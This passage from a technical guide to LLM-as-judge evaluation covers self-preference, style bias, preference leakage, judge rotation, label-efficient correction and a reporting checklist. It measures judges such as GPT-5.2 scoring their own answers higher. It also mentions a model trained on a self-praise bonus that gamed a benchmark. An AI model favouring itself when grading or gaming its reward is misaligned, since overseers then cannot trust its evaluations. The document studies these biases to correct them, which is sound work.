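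A rougher test needs no human labels, only several judges. In *CyclicJudge*, five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then scored one another's answers from 1 to 10:

| Model graded | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
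| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

GPT-5.2 scores its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini's. Qwen, Llama and Claude, which wrote neither set of answers, all score GPT's 0.11 to 0.19 points below Gemini's. GPT therefore favours itself by about 0.6 points relative to these neutral judges. Claude shows no such shift in its own favour, scoring its answers 0.16 points below Gemini's, while neutral judges score them 0.09 below on average.

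Qwen ties its own answers for first place, although every other judge ranks them last. *CyclicJudge* treats this as consistent with self-preference, but Qwen gives all five models between 7.87 and 8.02. Scores this close together improve the weakest model's relative standing, whether or not that model is the judge itself. GPT-5.2's shift is harder to explain without self-preference, though without human votes we can't rule out that it detects a real strength the other judges miss.

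A judge's general preferences can also look like family preference, because models from one developer often write in a similar style. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, measured several biases in five judges and found that style bias was by far the largest, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias never exceeded 0.04 on the same measure. Llama and two Gemini judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. The developer can test whether formatting caused the family preference by removing headings, bold type and bullet points from all answers, running the judge again and checking whether the preference disappears.

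Family preference can also be too small to matter. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. Remeli and Hardt's rankings hardly changed after correction for self-preference.

### When a judge helped to make the model

A judge may have influenced a ranked model's training even if the two come from different developers. The model's developer may have trained it on answers that the judge's model wrote, used the judge to provide the reward, or kept only the training examples that the judge scored highly. The model may then rank higher with that judge than its quality warrants, a problem known as preference leakage.

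Selection alone can produce it, without any family resemblance. Take the joint normal model from earlier, in which a judge's score correlates at 0.8 with quality, and suppose the developer releases a system that returns the best of 16 answers by that judge. True quality rises by 1.41 standard deviations. An improvement of that size should raise the average score from any judge of this accuracy by 1.13 standard deviations, but the judges see different gains:

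| Judge that grades the system | Rise in its average score |
|---|---|
| The judge that did the selecting | 1.77 |
| A relative whose errors correlate at 0.5 with that judge's errors | 1.45 |
| An unrelated judge with independent errors | 1.13 |

Selection favours answers that the first judge overrates, and a related judge overrates many of the same answers. Only the unrelated judge measures the gain correctly. Training a model on the selected answers would teach it some of their faults.

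A judge that was not used in training may still favor the traits that training rewarded, as two experiments described earlier suggest. Raychev and colleagues' oracle, which is related to the training judges, mostly preferred one group of trained models, while a different, larger model had almost no preference. In the CHERRL experiments, a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored higher on Arena-Hard than one trained without it, but followed instructions less well.

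The test compares gains, because a judge that is equally lenient before and after training cancels out:

1. Keep the version of the model from before the training or filtering.
2. Have both versions answer fresh prompts and compare each with the same anchor.
3. Grade the answers with a judge from the training judge's family, with at least two judges from unrelated families, and with people.
4. Compare the gains in win rate.

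Suppose the old version wins 40% of comparisons under every judge and with human raters. The new version wins 58% under the related judge, 47% and 48% under the unrelated ones, and 46% with human raters. Its gain is 18 points under the related judge but only 6 with human raters. Part of that excess may come from sensitivity, since a judge that separates answers more sharply shows a bigger gain for the same improvement. A second pair of models, with a similar gain with human raters and no link to the judge, can serve as a control. If the gain for that pair is 8 points under the same judge, about 10 of the 18 points remain as leakage.

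A cheaper design compares two models trained from the same starting point, one on answers from family A and the other on answers from family B. Suppose a judge from family A prefers the A-trained model in 60% of comparisons and a judge from family B prefers it in 44%. If each judge favors the model trained on its own family's answers by the same amount, the true preference for the A-trained model is 52%, and each judge adds 8 points to its favored model's win rate. Without human raters, this test can't detect a bias that both judges share.

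All of this requires knowing how each model was made. Developers of closed models seldom publish which models wrote or filtered their training data, so a report may have to list the link between judge and model as unknown.

### When more judges help

Averaging several judges reduces the errors on which they differ. *CyclicJudge* separates these from other sources of variation in a model's average score. With $n$ prompts, $m$ answers to each, and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance is

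$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts, the second from randomness in the model's answers, and the third from the remaining noise. The fourth comes from judges that are more lenient or stricter than the panel average, and it is the only term without $n$. With one judge, 80 prompts and one answer to each, the four terms for GPT-5.2 are 0.008, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.339. The choice of judge accounts for over 95% of the total, and more prompts would not reduce its share.

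That percentage overstates the effect on the ranking, because a judge that is equally lenient towards every model changes no ranks. But the judges on MT-Bench also differ in which model they score highest. Llama scores Claude highest, GPT-5.2 scores itself highest, and the other three judges and the panel score Gemini highest, though for Qwen it is a near tie. When *CyclicJudge* repeatedly drew a single judge at random, that judge's top model differed from the panel's in 49% to 51% of repetitions, whether the judge gave 5 scores per prompt or 50. The table of scores suggests that this is because Llama and GPT-5.2 always disagree with the panel and Qwen probably does so about half the time, which makes 2.5 judges out of 5.

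The remedy is to rotate the judges. The developer shuffles the prompts and assigns the judges in turn. With 80 prompts and five judges, each judge grades 16 prompts. Every judge then has the same weight in every model's average, so the differences in leniency cancel. This costs no more than using a single judge, if all judges cost the same. Having the same judge grade all models on a given prompt is sensible, because leniency then also cancels in each comparison.

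With a budget of $B$ scores per prompt, *CyclicJudge* compares three ways of using the panel. The variances leave out the differences between prompts, which affect all three alike:

| Method | Variance | Different top model from the panel's, $B=5$ | Same, $B=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random judge for each answer | $(\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | $(5\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ | 27% | 2.5% |
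| Judges in rotation | $(\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ | 20% | 0.2% |

Scoring each answer with all five judges does worse than rotation because the same budget covers fewer answers. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support, all three methods found the panel's top model every time, so rotation's advantage depends on the benchmark.

These percentages measure agreement with the panel, not with people. If all five judges overrate confident answers, their average does too, and rotating among them reproduces the error. Kohli found an error correlation of 0.39. At that level, the formula given earlier implies that three judges reduce the typical error on the gap between two models to 77% of a single judge's and nine reduce it to 68%, but no number of judges can bring it below 62%. Kohli measured errors on single items, and errors on whole models may be more or less correlated,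 but such a limit exists whenever the correlation is positive.

Adding judges can also make a ranking worse. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges matched the voters' ranking less closely than either of the two best judges did alone. Adding judges helps most when each is good on its own, they come from different families, and none is related to the ranked models.

Dropping each model's own judge from its average to remove self-preference can introduce a new error. In the MT-Bench scores above, Gemini's average falls from 8.75 to 8.47, which moves it from first place to third, while GPT's rises from 8.72 to 8.73. Gemini loses the score from its most lenient judge, which is Gemini itself, while GPT keeps Gemini's score of 9.71 and loses only a score close to its own average. A fair comparison of two models uses only judges unrelated to both. With Qwen, Llama and Claude as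 judges, Gemini leads GPT by 0.16 points.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A small set of human labels can remove a bias that every judge shares. Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 58% on all 4,400 prompts of a benchmark. People then label 400 of these prompts, chosen at random. On those 400, the judge's win rate is 57% and the human one is 51%. The judge's win rate is 6 points too high on the labelled prompts, so the corrected estimate for the full benchmark is 58 − 6 = 52%.

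The same sum can start from the human figure. People gave 51% on the sample, and the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was slightly harder for the model than the whole benchmark, by 58 − 57 = 1 point. In general,

$$\hat\theta = H_{\text{labelled}} + w\,(J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $H$ and $J$ are the human and judge win rates and $w$ is the weight given to the judge's information. This approach is known as prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's bias on average for any fixed $w$, but the choice of $w$ affects the noise.

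The simple correction has $w = 1$. Suppose the judge and the voters disagree on 24% of the labelled prompts. Only the judge picks the model on 60 of these prompts, and only the voter does on the other 36. The standard error is then 2.4 points, only slightly below the 2.5 points from the 400 human labels alone. The best weight is the covariance of the judge and human verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, which is 0.53 here. It gives an estimate of 51.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, about the same precision as 530 human labels without the judge.

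Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how large this saving can be. For verdicts with two values, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the graded model succeeds. A judge no more accurate than the model it grades can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

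If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right 90% of the time with its errors split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, $\rho^2$ is about 0.2. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 400 labels then give about as precise an estimate as 500 labels alone. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts wouldn't make the estimate any more precise.

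A win rate near 50% usually falls outside the theorem's condition, because even a mediocre judge agrees with people on more than half of all prompts, but the saving in labels is still modest. If the win rate is 50% and the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of prompts, with errors balanced in both directions, then $\rho = 2a - 1$, and saving more than half of the labels requires agreement above 85%. Noisy votes make that level of agreement unattainable. If single voters side with the majority 78% of the time, as in the earlier example, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would increase the effective number of labels by only 46%. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as judge less than doubled the effective number of labels for all six models. On MMLU, the number more than doubled only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

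To correct a ranking, the developer needs a separate correction for each model, because the judge's bias differs between models. In an extreme case from Dorner and colleagues, a judge knows the answers to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Model A answers those correctly plus another 5%, and model B answers them correctly plus another 15%. Measured against the judge's answers, A scores 95% and B scores 85%, because each model loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. The judge is fairly accurate, yet it ranks the models in the wrong order.

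Correcting ten models separately with 400 labels each takes 4,000 labels. A developer can use fewer labels by having people compare only the pairs of models whose order is in dispute, using both models' answers to a random sample of prompts. Labelling only the prompts on which judges disagree would bias the correction unless the developer weights the labels to compensate.

### Calibrated ratings for a new model

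Kargi and Salinas propose a method to correct judges' tendency to exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. It needs human labels for earlier models but not for the model under test.

The exaggeration arises partly because a Bradley-Terry fit normally counts every win the same, however narrow. If voters prefer the stronger of two models on 60% of prompts, the gap is 70 Elo points. A judge that consistently detects small advantages may prefer it on 75%, which gives a gap of 191 points even though many of those wins are narrow.

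Their judge scores both answers on six criteria from 1 to 10, in both orders, and $s$ is the average score difference. They record a win probability $\sigma(\beta s)$ instead of a win, loss or tie, and fit $\beta$ so that the probabilities match human votes. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a lead of 1 point would count as 62% of a win and a lead of 6 points as 95%. The Bradley-Terry fit uses these fractions in place of whole wins.

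When each of 55 models was held out in turn, the resulting ratings differed from the human ones by 17.9 Elo points on average. With ordinary wins and losses, the average error was between 27.5 and 63.4 points, depending on the judge. An 18-point error is still too large to order neighbouring models on a leaderboard, since an 18-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes.

They also give each new model an interval, by a method called split conformal prediction. For every earlier model $i$, they divide the error of the judge-based rating by its bootstrap standard error:

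$$S_i = \frac{|\text{Elo}_{\text{judge},i} - \text{Elo}_{\text{human},i}|}{SE_i}.$$

With 54 earlier models and a target of 90%, the multiplier $\hat q$ is the 50th smallest of these ratios. If $\hat q$ is 2.5 and a new model has a judge-based rating of 1,540 with a standard error of 12, its interval is 1,540 ± 30. An ordinary bootstrap interval reflects only the noise in the judge's verdicts, while this one also allows for the usual disagreement between judge and voters.

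The 90% guarantee holds on average over new models that resemble the earlier ones. It doesn't cover a model whose developer trained it against this judge. That model's rating may be far too high without any sign of it in the interval, so the model needs its own human labels.

### A reporting checklist

A published win-rate ranking should state:

1. The judge's exact version, the dates of the runs, the instructions, the output format and the reasoning setting.
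2. The number and source of the prompts, the anchor, the order of the answers, the treatment of ties and the share of cut-off answers.
3. Which ranked models share a family with the judge, and which ones their developers trained or filtered with the judge or a relative. Where this is unknown, say so.
4. Each win rate with its interval, and which neighbouring models a paired bootstrap cannot separate.
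5. The share of verdicts that change when the same judge runs again, and Kendall's tau between the runs.
6. Tau between the main judge and at least two judges from other families, every clear reversal, and whether the top model changes.
7. The members of any panel, how they divided the prompts, and how strongly their errors correlate.
8. The number of human labels, who gave them, how the prompts for labelling were chosen, and the gap between judge and human win rates for every model.
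9. The judge's preference for its own family after allowing for the strength of the models.
10. Both the raw and the corrected ranking, with the method of correction.
11. For any model that a judge helped to train or select, its gain under that judge's family, under unrelated judges and among people.
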